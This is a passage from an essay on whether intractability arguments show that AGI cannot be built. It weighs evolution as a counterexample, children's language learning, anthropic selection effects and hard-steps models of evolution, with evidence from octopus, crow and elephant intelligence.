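If the two methods are otherwise equally efficient, the new one saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. To save half of them, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. So an assumption about hardness can be false even though the problem is about as hard in practice as people thought. For SAT, by contrast, the hardness assumption may well be true, but people use solvers to solve many large instances anyway.

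Other limits do not depend on any unproved assumption. Fischer and Rabin's proven bound for Presburger arithmetic means that some fairly short statements about addition are too hard for any computer to decide, however intelligent its software. In a Reddit discussion from about 2016, a commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who studied complexity theory, gave a more familiar example from the board game Go. Even a computer the size of a galaxy may be unable to work out who would win from a random position if both sides played perfectly. The commenter also mentioned breaking a well-designed cipher, though the security of most ciphers is unproved.

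The writer Gwern replied that people can often get around a hard problem instead of solving it. For example, a spy who cannot break a cipher can break into the laptop used to type the message. lazygraduatestudent considered this beside the point, since the cipher would remain unbroken, but agreed that such limits would not keep machines below the human level. A program does not have to play Go perfectly to beat every human player, because perfect play is too hard for people as well. An AGI only has to match people, so a problem that no possible machine can solve is an obstacle to AGI only if people can solve it.

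The one exception is building the AGI in the first place. People have not yet done it, so it could be one of the problems that are too hard for everyone. lazygraduatestudent thought it might take centuries or even millennia. But general intelligence, unlike a perfect analysis of a Go position, has already been produced at least once, by natural selection.

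## Evolution as a counterexample

Natural selection has limited resources and no foresight, yet it produced the human brain. Critics of the search argument turn this into a reductio, which refutes a claim by deriving something false from it:

1. Suppose that no physical process with limited resources can find a design for general intelligence.
2. Natural selection is a physical process with limited resources.
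3. Natural selection therefore cannot have produced human intelligence.
4. It did, so the supposition is false.

A pessimist can accept this reductio and still believe that nobody will build an AGI, because the search argument is about builders. But the usual reason for that belief is that intelligent designs are rare in a vast space, and they were just as rare when natural selection produced one. The pessimist therefore needs an obstacle that stops engineers but did not stop evolution.

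### Moravec and the cost of design

The roboticist Hans Moravec took evolution as an example of how to shorten the search for intelligence, as well as proof that intelligence is possible. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he accepts that the number of possibilities to examine when looking for the best way to assemble a set of components usually grows exponentially with the number of components. He argues that evolution and engineers both face this problem and avoid most of it by working in stages, developing small parts first, then combining them into larger parts, and so on.

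Suppose a device has 100 components, each of which comes in two versions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible devices, or about 10³⁰. A designer who instead divides the device into ten parts of ten components and perfects each part separately has to examine only 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 possibilities, plus perhaps another thousand to plan how the parts fit together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible device. The method also requires some way to tell whether a part is good before the whole device exists. Moravec points out that evolution built in this way, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals.

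He concludes that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He also makes the reverse claim, that nature should not contain anything too difficult for human technology to build. That is false if it refers to the technology of 1978, when no chemist could make a living cell from scratch. It is more plausible as a claim about what technology could eventually do, but that version includes no date.

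Moravec thought that computers were about a million times too slow, that engineers could close this gap in ten years, and that machines might match people soon afterwards. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), in a file labelled with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times more computing power. This objection is compatible with everything Moravec says about evolution. A brain proves that some design works, but people who lack the right ideas may not find it, however fast their computers are.

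### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" for within centuries:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it, there will be AI before long.

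Comparing evolution with engineers suggests more than that building intelligence is possible. Evolution produced intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster.

Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had help from a superior intelligence or some other non-mechanical process, that it needed an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. He suggests adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes premise 2 more plausible, because it now starts from a process that involved no miracle. The revision does not refute people who believe in divine help or extraordinary luck, but they must now reject premise 1 instead and say which fact about the history of life they dispute.

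Shulman and Bostrom find two steps in premise 2. The first is that, since evolution produced intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution. The second is that, since it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers. They point out that the second step depends on how good engineers are at solving problems, and the history of life contains no evidence about that. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need evolution as a premise, since good enough engineers could solve problems that evolution could not.

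Chalmers's comparison is therefore incomplete. Engineers have foresight, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to experiment on. Whether foresight makes up for the difference depends on how much trial and error evolution needed and how much of it engineers can avoid.

### Does evolution face an intractable problem?

Complexity theorists have asked whether evolution can do everything people credit it with. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, start with the classical theory of rationality in cognitive science, which says that people choose the action with the highest expected value. Calculating this is intractable in general, so the theory does not explain how anybody decides anything in time. Three rival theories describe minds that work fast, and rely on evolution to explain how such minds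 arose.

Rich and colleagues define evolution's task as a mathematical problem. An organism can meet any situation *s* in a set *S*. It perceives the situation as *p*(*s*), and its cognitive architecture *C* responds with one or more actions. A function *m* rates these actions from 0 (as bad as possible) to 1 (as good as possible). The task is to find, within a given class of architectures, a *C* that satisfies

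(1/|*S*|) × Σ *m*(*C*(*p*(*s*)), *s*) ≥ *v*ₘᵢₙ and cost(*C*) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ,

where the sum runs over all situations in *S*. In words, the average quality of the organism's actions must reach a minimum, and the cost of its thinking must stay below a maximum. Each theory allows a different class of architectures:

| Theory | How the mind chooses | Finding such a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rationality | Works out the value of every option and takes the best | Tractable |
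| Resource rationality | Uses shortcuts that balance good choices against the cost of thinking | Intractable |
| Adaptive toolbox | Applies simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the information | Intractable |
| Massive modularity | Combines many specialised mechanisms, each of which uses little information | Intractable |

The intractability proofs start from a known NP-hard puzzle, Exact Cover by 3-Sets. The puzzle is like that of a host who has a list of trios willing to share a table and must choose trios from it so that every guest sits at exactly one table. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into an adaptation problem for each of the three rival theories. A fast general method for finding the minds these theories describe would therefore solve every seating puzzle quickly.

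Classical rationality avoids this problem because one short program, which lists all the options and picks the best, is right for every environment. Evolution only has to supply that program, but running it in a complicated situation would take an organism far longer than a lifetime. Rich and colleagues conclude that the three rival theories have shifted the difficulty from the mind to evolution without reducing it.

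This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the word "evolution" explains how people came to have fast minds. But it does not show that the three theories are false, because evolution may have faced an easy case of the adaptation problem.

Rich and colleagues reply to the objection that evolution is random and has no goal. They say they do not assume otherwise, and that random search has the same limits as any other efficient computation. The objection that evolution's solutions only have to be good enough also falls short, because their formula allows *v*ₘᵢₙ to be low. A better answer is that nobody set evolution a problem it had to solve. Many lineages died out, and nothing required the rest to become intelligent. A method that fails on most adaptation problems could still have succeeded on Earth.

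### Evolution without an end point

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, asks whether evolution can reach even a local peak, a genome that no single mutation would improve. He uses a standard model in which a genome has *n* positions and each position's contribution to fitness depends on *K* others. If *K* is 0 or 1, a computer can find the fittest genome in polynomial time. If *K* is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path takes exponentially many steps to reach a peak.

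A population can also take very long to reach a peak that is the only one and has a short path leading to it. Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem about some single-peaked landscapes where the summit can be reached from any point in at most *n* uphill steps. A population that takes uphill steps at random will nearly always miss this short path, and will instead take a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

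These results suggest that evolution can fail to reach the best design, but a population on one of these long paths still gets fitter with every step. Kaznatcheev cites a laboratory experiment in which bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. He grants that they may have been moving between nearby peaks, but suggests thinking of evolution as "a process, not a destination". The human brain does not have to be a peak, so a pessimist would have to show that intelligence appears only near the end of an exponentially long path.

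Little is known about how common such paths are in nature. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that they cannot occur when the relevant interactions between genes form a tree, a network without loops. In that case evolution reaches a local peak in a few steps, whichever uphill steps it takes. A review of the field, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), calls the length of evolutionary paths underexplored.

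### A friendly world

If the worst case were a reliable guide, evolution could not have produced human minds under three of the four theories, and under the fourth, people could not make decisions in time. But people do exist, and they usually make decisions in time, so the problems that evolution and human minds have been solving are easier than the general problem that Rich and colleagues define. Their result is mainly evidence against using worst-case analysis to find out what evolution can do.

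Van Rooij had made a similar point about models of the mind. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) explain that a model of a mental ability can be NP-hard merely because it is too general and covers things people cannot do. Their example is a salesperson who has to find a short route through many cities. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary maps, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the salesperson just has to drive round it. A few cities inside the circle make the problem only a little harder.

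Rich and colleagues suspect that the world must somehow be "friendly" to minds, and perhaps to evolution too, in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. They admit that this is not yet an explanation. They also think evolution probably did not design every fast mental process in advance, but produced minds that work out many of their own strategies.

Three of the four authors, Rich, de Haan and van Rooij, later helped to write the 2024 paper that claims to prove that building AGI by machine learning is intractable. A friendly world is a problem for that claim, because engineers live in the same world. If its regularities helped natural selection find a human mind, they may also help a learning program. A theorem about arbitrary environments gives no reason to think that the world is friendly to evolution but unfriendly to engineers.

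### P = NP or a near-miracle

Guerzhoy argues that the existence of people poses a dilemma for sceptics who rely on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Suppose that a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language, and that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, and the problem was tractable, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.

Guerzhoy grants that someone can believe in the unlikely event without contradiction. Doubting P ≠ NP is rare among computer scientists, but he thinks it is much more reasonable than believing in such an event. He therefore argues that assuming P ≠ NP in a debate about language models may beg the question.

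The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution had to produce intelligence at only one size. As with protein folding, a search that takes exponential time may still be feasible at that size. Evolution might also have solved an easy instance of a hard problem, like the cities on a circle. Or the search time might grow faster than every polynomial but slower than an exponential, as 2^√*n* does.

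These possibilities do little to support the claim that intelligence cannot be built. Each would explain how evolution could complete the search without a miracle, which makes it more plausible that somebody else could complete it too.

### Four billion years

Evolution had four billion years, but even that much time adds little to what an exponential search can cover. If the length of a search doubles with every extra bit, a searcher with four billion years can handle only 32 more bits than a searcher with one year, because four billion is about 2³². In DNA, where each letter carries two bits, that is 16 letters.

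Evolution also ran many trials at once. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023) estimates that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. Crockford, a geologist who worked on the estimate, dates the first of them to at least 3.8 billion years ago. If every cell counts as one blind trial, the higher figure allows a search of about 133 bits, because 2¹³³ is roughly 10⁴⁰. At two bits per letter, that is equivalent to 66 letters of DNA, while an average bacterial gene has about 1,000.

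By coincidence, Dawkins's line from *Hamlet* also contains about 133 bits. If each of those 10⁴⁰ cells had typed 28 characters at random, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one produced the line. So a blind search using every cell in the history of life could be expected to find roughly one short sentence. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar argument by Eric Baum, who guessed that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures had existed and concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force.

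Vast resources go much further when costs grow slowly. This table gives the largest problem that a searcher could afford at each end of Baum's range:

| Trials needed for a problem of size *n* | Largest *n* with 10³⁰ trials | Largest *n* with 10⁴⁰ trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | about 100 | about 133 |
| 1.01ⁿ | about 6,900 | about 9,300 |
| 2^√*n* | about 9,900 | about 17,700 |
| *n*¹⁰ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
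| *n*⁴ | about 32 million | 10 billion |

Ten billion times as many trials add only 33 to the size of the problem that can be solved in the top row, but multiply it by more than 300 in the bottom row. Aeons are therefore long enough for a search that needs a large polynomial number of trials, or even an exponential number if it grows slowly enough, but not for a blind search through sequences as long as a gene. Anyone who thinks that deep time explains human intelligence has to accept that the search was guided.

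Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, show that some guidance may not be enough. They calculate how long a population takes to discover a gene with a new function when most changes to the sequence do not affect fitness. A random sequence differs from any given target in about three-quarters of its letters, because there are four letters to choose from. A sequence closer than this tends to drift away, because more mutations lead away from the target than towards it. The expected time to discover the gene grows exponentially with its length, even if a broad region around the target also counts as success. Searching with many separate populations does not solve the problem, and neither does sex, which speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length.

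Their proposed solution is that evolution repeatedly starts close to the target. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, which leaves a spare that can change without harm. Suppose the spare is 1,000 letters long and two letters away from a useful new gene. Each letter can change into three others, so there are 3,000 possible mutations. The chance that the first two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. For a gene twice as long, it is one in 18 million. Most copies mutate away from the target and never reach it, but the number of copies needed grows only as a power of the gene's length, and living things produce plenty of copies.

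This resembles Moravec's account of design in stages, because in both a searcher avoids an exponential search by starting from something that already works. A searcher may also get past a hard region by changing the kind of solution it looks for. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* applies this idea to the origin of complex cells. Engineers do both when they reuse old designs and drop an approach that stops producing improvements.

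### Children

Human intelligence develops anew in every child, even if evolution produced it only once. Children learn to behave like the people around them, and they do so to a far higher standard than slightly beating chance. This is roughly the task that the Ingenia Theorem was supposed to rule out.

Children do not need exponentially many examples to learn to hold a conversation. If someone talked to a child at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth to age 18, the child would hear about 950 million words. Real children hear far fewer, and can hold a conversation long before they are 18. They also see, touch and try things out, and other people correct them, but all of this happens within the same few thousand days.

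Nearly every child learns to talk, and billions have done so. Luck cannot explain that, even if the evolution of intelligence was a freak event on a single planet. Learning human behaviour must therefore be feasible for a system with the right inductive bias. At least part of that bias is inherited, and the inherited part has to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

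Engineers would not have to find the same bias that children have, even if a pessimist is right that finding it was the hard part and that evolution did that work. A machine might make up for a worse bias with more data. A language model can train on the writing of millions of people, far more than a child ever hears speak.

Children learn from adults who already speak and reason, so their success does not explain how the first speakers learned without such adults. But engineers, like children, can draw on an existing culture.

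### Ways out for the pessimist

Some pessimists deny that the mind is a computation. That would explain how people can exist even though no program could match them, but pessimists who say this give up the search argument, as Marks does in his case against AI. Van Rooij and colleagues cannot give this explanation, because they assume that human cognition is computation.

Denying that the mind is a computation may not rule out intelligent machines. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denies that it works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that both views still allow the brain to be a physical mechanism, so engineers could try to build a machine that uses the same processes. To answer him, a pessimist would have to hold that something non-physical, which nobody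 can reproduce, affects what the brain does. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, although he does not regard the matter as settled.

A more modest pessimist can say that the search was feasible for a planet but needs more computation than a company or a state could supply. If the number of trials grew as *n*¹⁰, for example, evolution could have solved a problem ten times larger than a searcher with 10³⁰ trials could. This claim depends on estimates of how much computation evolution used and how much of it engineers can skip. It would also weaken as computers improve and engineers find better methods, unlike an argument from intractability.

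The remaining reply is that the search for a human-like bias really is hopeless, and evolution succeeded on Earth by luck, against enormous odds. Explanations that need such odds are almost always wrong in everyday life, but this one is harder to dismiss because a planet where evolution failed would have nobody on it to notice.

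## Whether evolution's success was luck

Any species intelligent enough to study its own origins will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, even if evolution fails to do so almost everywhere else. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only in places that produced them. Because of this bias, the existence of humans is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

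### Two universes

Two hypothetical universes each have 10²² planets that bear life. In the easy universe, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, so there are 10²¹ civilisations. In the hard universe, it evolves on one in 10²⁰, so there are 100. Scholars in each of those 100 civilisations can point out that natural selection produced them with limited resources and no foresight. If they infer from this that intelligence evolves easily, they are wrong, and they could not have discovered the error from their existence alone.

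Most inferences from evolution do not have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with bats' sonar. A civilisation could arise on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth would probably have none. Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example. Suppose that sonar exists either on 1% of the planets that have observers or on all of them, and that both possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

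An appeal to luck still needs enough planets for the luck to happen on. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate how strongly one observer's existence supports each possible value of *p*, the chance that observers arise at a given habitable site. With *N* sites, the support is proportional to

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is the probability that at least one site produces observers. In the hard universe *p* is 10⁻²⁰ and *N* is 10²², so this probability is practically 1, as it is in the easy universe. With only 10¹⁸ planets it would be about 1%, and the existence of an observer would favour the easy universe by about 100 to 1. By this reckoning, existence counts only against universes in which nobody was likely to exist. Under Shulman and Bostrom's hypothesis of Hard Intelligence, one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. The observable universe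 has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so anyone who believes that hypothesis also has to believe that the universe extends unimaginably far beyond what astronomers can see. Some cosmological theories do make it infinite.

This weakens Guerzhoy's dilemma, in which a sceptic must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is much easier to believe if the event only had to happen somewhere, because anyone who asks about it lives where it happened.

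### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn so little from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should think of themselves as picked at random from a reference class of observers, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

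Their example is a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone created knows these rules, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under SSA, you had a 100% chance of such a room if the coin landed heads and a 1% chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.
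- Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two factors cancel, and the probability of heads is 50%.

The same rules give very different verdicts on the two universes. Suppose that both seem equally likely at first and that all civilisations have the same population:

| | Easy universe | Hard universe |
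|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | ½ | ½ |
| Number of civilisations | 10²¹ | 100 |
| Share of civilisations that find evolution succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| Probability under SSA | ½ | ½ |
| Weight under SIA (initial probability × civilisations) | 5 × 10²⁰ | 50 |
| Probability under SIA | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, people learn nothing from their existence about how easily intelligence evolves. Under SIA, their existence favours the easy universe by 10¹⁹ to 1, the same ratio someone would get by ignoring the selection effect and treating Earth as a random planet with life. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the effect is so strong that hardly any other evidence could matter. Even if biology favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to risk ten billion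 dollars to win a cent by betting that Hard Intelligence is false.

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA look sensible. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call has good reason to think the coin landed tails. One can object that the people in the directory exist whether or not they are called, whereas nobody exists beforehand, waiting to be born.

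SIA also has consequences that many people find absurd. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under SIA, anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Brewer and colleagues describe a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has never seen the sky. Using a rule that behaves like SIA in this case, and starting from very open-minded assumptions, she could conclude with 99.9% confidence that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

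SSA has an awkward consequence of its own, the Doomsday argument. About 50 billion people have been born so far. If you are a random sample from everyone who will ever live, being born this early makes a final total of 100 billion people 100 times as likely as 10 trillion, other things being equal. Some philosophers adopted SIA because it cancels this factor of 100. SSA also requires a choice of reference class, which can change the answer, although Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

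Even SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as fast as possible. If it usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and another civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. But SIA almost rules out the possibility that the odds of intelligence evolving are as long as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle which rule is correct. For those who reject SIA, whether evolution was lucky depends on facts that the selection effect does not guarantee, such as when the main steps in evolution happened and whether any of them happened twice.

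### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, which is the same order of magnitude as the lifetime of the Sun, although the two durations have no obvious connection. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. It would be an odd coincidence if the typical time matched the life of a star. Carter therefore favoured the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. In that case it never evolves on most planets, and on the few lucky ones it probably evolves late in the time available.

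Carter explained this by hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that their expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. Suppose that *n* hard steps have to happen in order within a window of length *τ*. A hard step is about as likely to happen in any one million years as in any other. So on a planet where all *n* happen in time, their dates are like *n* points that land at random on a line, and *n* random points divide a line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. As Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, shows, the average date of step number *r* is

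*t*ᵣ = *rτ*/(*n* + 1),

and the average gap is *τ*/(*n* + 1). The time left over after the last step has the same average length.

The difficulty of the steps does not appear in the formula. If one step were a million times less likely, successful planets would be a million times rarer, but the timing of the steps on those planets would look the same. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) concludes that the early appearance of life on Earth does not show that life begins easily.

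Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from Hanson in which a person has to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so normally you could tell them apart by how long each one took. Suppose instead that people get only one hour to open all five, and you hear only about those who succeed. A typical success might take 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You could still identify the two easy locks, but you couldn't tell the other three apart. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successes you hear about.

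Applied to Earth, the formula fits quite well. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it too hot in about another billion, so *τ* is about 5.5 billion years. With Carter's preferred figure of six hard steps, the average gap is 5.5/7, or about 0.8 billion years. The dates below are in billions of years after Earth formed:

| Possible hard step | Average date from the formula | Approximate actual date |
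|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.8 | before 1.0 |
| Photosynthesising bacteria | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Sexual reproduction | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Large animals | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Humans | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Carter warns that on any one planet the dates would scatter by at least as much as the average gap, so a close match is partly an accident. Biologists can also choose the steps from a long list of important events. Watson's (2008) best guess is four steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that slow but reliable processes may have used up part of the window, which would leave less time for hard steps and lower their estimated number.

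The model is better at ruling out long chains of hard steps. On successful planets, the chance that the last of *n* hard steps comes by time *t* is (*t*/*τ*)^*n*. For seven steps with 1.1 billion years to spare, Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's figure of 21%, which is 0.8⁷. For 50 steps, the chance would be about one in 70,000. They also infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were six hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the last two would fall within six million years of each other on fewer than 1% of successful planets. So the luck may have been enormous, but it cannot have been spread over hundreds of small improvements to the brain.

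### Estimating the odds

Carter's model assumes that the steps were hard. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead use the dates of four transitions to estimate how hard they were: the origin of life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence. For the expected time each transition takes, they start from a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, between the division time of a bacterium and 10¹⁹ years. They then update on the fossil dates and correct for the fact that fossils can be studied only on planets where intelligence evolved.

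The table shows the probability they give to two claims before and after taking the dates into account. The first is that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of completing all the transitions in time. The second is that this chance is better than 1 in 10²⁴.

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100: before | After | Better than 1 in 10²⁴: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
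| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 94% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 84% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 71% | 11% |

With all four transitions included, they are 89% confident that the odds are worse than 1 in 10²⁴, which would probably make humanity the only civilisation in the observable universe.

The dates matter less here than the table suggests. They are strong evidence against very fast transitions, since a step that usually takes a million years would hardly have taken a billion. But they barely distinguish a typical time of a trillion years from one of a billion billion years, because successful planets would look the same in either case. The probability of the slowest cases therefore depends on the upper limit of the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, in the model with three transitions, the limit would have to be as low as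 about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that the chance of success was better than 1 in 10. They consider a limit that low unreasonable.

Their reason is a version of the search argument. A transition that needs one particular combination of *N* two-way choices takes a time proportional to 2^*N*, and they compare this to a protein finding its folded shape at random, as in Levinthal's paradox. They point out that before life began there was no natural selection to produce proteins that fold quickly. This is a fair point about the origin of life, but the comparison holds for intelligence only if the necessary genetic changes were useless until they all came together. They mention one theory of language on which this might be true, and another on which natural selection shaped language gradually, as it did the eye. Using their result to show that intelligence is hard to find requires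 care, because a prior that allows for such long searches already gives weight to the possibility that there was no gradual path.

The result also depends on SSA or something close to it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would undermine it, since SIA rules out extremely slow transitions. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* objects to the assumption that intelligent life elsewhere must pass through the same transitions as life on Earth. The essay compares this to using the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same shift will happen on other planets. If there are many other routes to intelligence, even a very unlikely route on Earth says little about the total odds. (The essay itself does not expect human-like intelligence elsewhere, because only one species on Earth has it.)

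However, newer evidence makes it less likely that the origin of life was luck. Biologists now think that the last common ancestor of all living things may have lived 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates that this early date favours a fast start over a slow one by about 13 to 1, even after allowing for the selection effect. Someone who began with even odds should now be 93% confident that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions, but someone who began 1,000 to 1 in favour of a slow start should still favour it by 77 to 1. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early date does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

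### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The main reason to think that steps such as the origin of eukaryotes were improbable is that they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that an easy step can also look unique.

A step may have happened several times and left only one surviving lineage. Plants and algae inherited photosynthesis from a cell that absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and many biologists treated this as a unique event. Then they learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthesis in the same way about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had died out a billion years ago, fossil hunters would almost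 certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

Evolution's first success at something can also keep it from happening again. The first organisms to release oxygen through photosynthesis may have outcompeted any later ones before they could become established. The oxygen then destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began, which made a second origin of life much less likely, however easy the first one was.

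Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live anywhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need about 88% of today's level, so no earlier species could have built an industry that runs on combustion. If people could not have lived on a younger Earth, their late arrival is no surprise, and luck is not needed to explain Carter's coincidence.

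Carter had considered oxygen in 2007, replying that living things produced it, so its rise may itself have followed from a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the hard-steps model survives if the rise of oxygen was improbable, but they cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea by making the last two transitions impossible until there was enough oxygen. This made fast transitions more plausible, but their analysis still gave a probability of more than 60% to odds worse than one in a trillion.

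Mills and colleagues remove one reason for believing in hard steps by explaining the same dates without them. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their account does not show that any particular step was easy. Telescope observations may help to determine which steps were hard. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was one, for example, astronomers should find that Earth-like planets rarely have oxygen-rich atmospheres.

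### Octopuses, crows and elephants

A civilisation is bound to find intelligence in its own ancestors, but it need not find any in other branches of the family tree. Intelligence that evolved separately is therefore evidence that the selection effect does not explain away. Shulman and Bostrom give three examples:

- The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless use tools, remember what they learn and communicate by sight. For their body size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles.
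- The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training.
- The ancestors of elephants and humans separated about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

If evolving this level of intelligence from the worm-like ancestor had required astronomical luck, several other lineages would probably not have done it too. So this part of the evolution of intelligence was probably not hard, at least on a planet like Earth.

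Octopuses, crows and humans inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so their separate evolution of intelligence does not show that the earlier steps were likely. If the first neurons were a fluke, all these animals benefited from it. They may also have shared less obvious luck. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that was already present in a common ancestor. Likewise, some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor of these animals may have made large brains possible much later. Shulman and Bostrom add that Earth may be unusually favourable, in its geology or its place in the solar system, and every lineage would have shared that advantage.

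The evidence also does not cover the last step to humans, since no other lineage reached the human level. An octopus's cleverness, like a chess program's, may not extend to general intelligence. Shulman concludes that at least one of three things must be true: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems, the step from animals like crows to humans was hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

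The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence on Earth is weaker evidence of luck than it seems. The first species to reach that level may stop others from following, and people have driven many species to extinction. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, such as the Neanderthals, before our own species took over. They also cite a comparative study that found some precursor in other animals for every higher mental ability in humans.

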